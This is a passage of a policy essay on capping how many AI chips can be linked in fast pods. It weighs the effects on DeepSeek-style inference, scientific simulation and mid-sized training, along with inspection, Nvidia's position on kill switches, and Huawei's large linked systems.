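Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 chips reflects the models of 2024, when some of the best models could run on about ten chips. They expected larger groups to be more efficient, up to perhaps 128 chips. Developers now have a reason to use even larger groups for large mixture-of-experts models, because spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with more memory for users' conversations and lets each expert process more tokens at a time.

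Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin racks have 72 chips each, so a company that buys whole racks could fit only one in a pod capped at 128 chips. Google's Ironwood system, announced in 2025, can join up to 9,216 chips in one fast network, although operators can divide it into much smaller groups.

Published deployments of DeepSeek's models fall on both sides of the cap. The SGLang Team used 96 H100s in its 2025 test. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes groups of 32 chips for reading prompts and 320 for writing answers. DeepSeek later reduced the writing group to 144, which is still too large for the pod.

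The reading and writing groups also have to communicate quickly. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results that it needs for writing the answer. For DeepSeek-V3, these take about 70 KB per token, or 700 MB for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. Sending them between pods at 1 Mb/s would take an hour and a half, so both groups would have to be in the same pod. With DeepSeek's later group sizes, that pod would need 176 chips.

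DeepSeek-V3 could still run under a 128-chip limit. The pod's H100s have 10,240 GB of memory, about 15 times what the model's parameters need at one byte each. The owner would have to use smaller groups of chips, at a higher cost per answer. DeepSeek's change from 320 chips to 144 suggests that the largest group is not essential.

Scher and Thiergart suggest smaller pods for owners who want higher throughput, so that the text still fits through the slow outside connection. But mixture-of-experts models often reach high throughput by using larger groups of chips, so a regulator would probably have to raise the outside limit instead.

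### Science and mid-sized training

CNAS expects a limit on fast links to leave most uses of high-end chips unaffected, but it gives no measurements. Scientific computing is a likely exception. An atmospheric simulation, for example, divides space into cells and calculates how each one changes from one time step to the next. Chips that handle neighbouring regions must exchange boundary values after every step.

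Suppose a simulation is too large for one pod, and each pod of 128 H100s handles a cube with 3,200 cells along each side. This leaves about 310 bytes of memory per cell. If the pod sends five 8-byte numbers for every cell on the cube's six faces, it sends 2.5 GB per step. At 1 Mb/s, sending this data takes five and a half hours, so a thousand steps would take more than seven months.

At the US export bureau's example limit of 1 GB/s, the exchange would take 2.5 seconds. Even this could be a serious delay, since each chip can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds. An ordinary simulation can't put off its exchanges for a hundred steps, as DiLoCo can, because the next step depends on them.

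Regulators could exempt scientific centres and check that they were not training AI models. They might adapt a method that Scher and Thiergart describe for checking AI work. Inspectors would briefly examine the code, record the chips' power use and data traffic while it ran, and later check that the pattern had not changed. The centre would have to reveal some confidential code, and each new kind of simulation would need a new inspection.

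Mid-sized training runs would be slower but still possible. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 128 H100s would need about five and a half months, compared with three weeks for 1,024. The delay would burden a university or start-up, though fine-tuning and smaller experiments would fit easily in one pod.

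### Repairs and false alarms

O'Gara and colleagues warn that sealed enclosures meant to protect chips from tampering could interfere with cooling and keep technicians from repairing faulty chips. False alarms could also interrupt work. If each chip raised one every ten years, an operator with 16,384 chips would have four or five a day. Any of these might stop the whole run in a large training cluster, but would affect at most 128 chips if the chips were in separate pods.

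RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* shows how much such protection can restrict a facility. RAND's aim is security rather than limiting links between chips. It says operators could build these centres today with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses.

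### What chip makers have said and done

Nvidia opposes controls that would let someone else disable its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its products should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure its customers.

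Reber's objection applies most clearly to an adjustable cap, which an outside authority can lower after the sale. A permanent group needs no remote access, and the manufacturer can tell buyers about the limit in advance. Nvidia has already sold a chip on these terms, the A800, whose links it permanently slowed to comply with the 2022 export rule.

Chip makers also restrict their products when it is profitable. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which charges customers for a licence to unlock certain chip functions. They add that some buyers have connected gaming cards for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, so Nvidia might benefit from hardware that prevented this. CNAS suggests that the US government encourage the necessary research by promising better access to export markets for companies that add the required security features.

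### Huawei's linked systems

A built-in limit affects only the manufacturers that adopt it. Buyers who dislike it can buy from other suppliers, and the Chinese company Huawei already sells systems that make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in one fast optical network. Each chip does 16-bit arithmetic at about a third of the speed of an Nvidia GB200, but together they perform about 300 quadrillion operations per second, nearly twice as many as a 72-chip GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis estimated that the system uses about four times as much electricity as the rack, which matters less in a country with plenty of power.

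In September 2025 Huawei announced a much larger system, the Atlas 950, due in late 2026. It connects 8,192 chips, each with about half the H100's speed for 8-bit numbers but more than twice its link bandwidth. If the system achieved 22 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed, as DeepSeek did on H800s, it would take about eight months to perform as many operations as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

Huawei still needs enough chips to build such systems. Ansari reports conflicting assessments of China's chip industry, one that it is generations behind in key areas and another that it has made rapid progress recently. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own development, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion.

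External limits can apply to any manufacturer's chips if the host country admits inspectors. To comply with a cap of 128 chips, China would have to divide a CloudMatrix 384 into three pods and an Atlas 950 into 64. It would lose the large, fast network that compensates for Huawei's slower chips, so the same cap would hurt China more than it would a country that can buy Nvidia's best chips.
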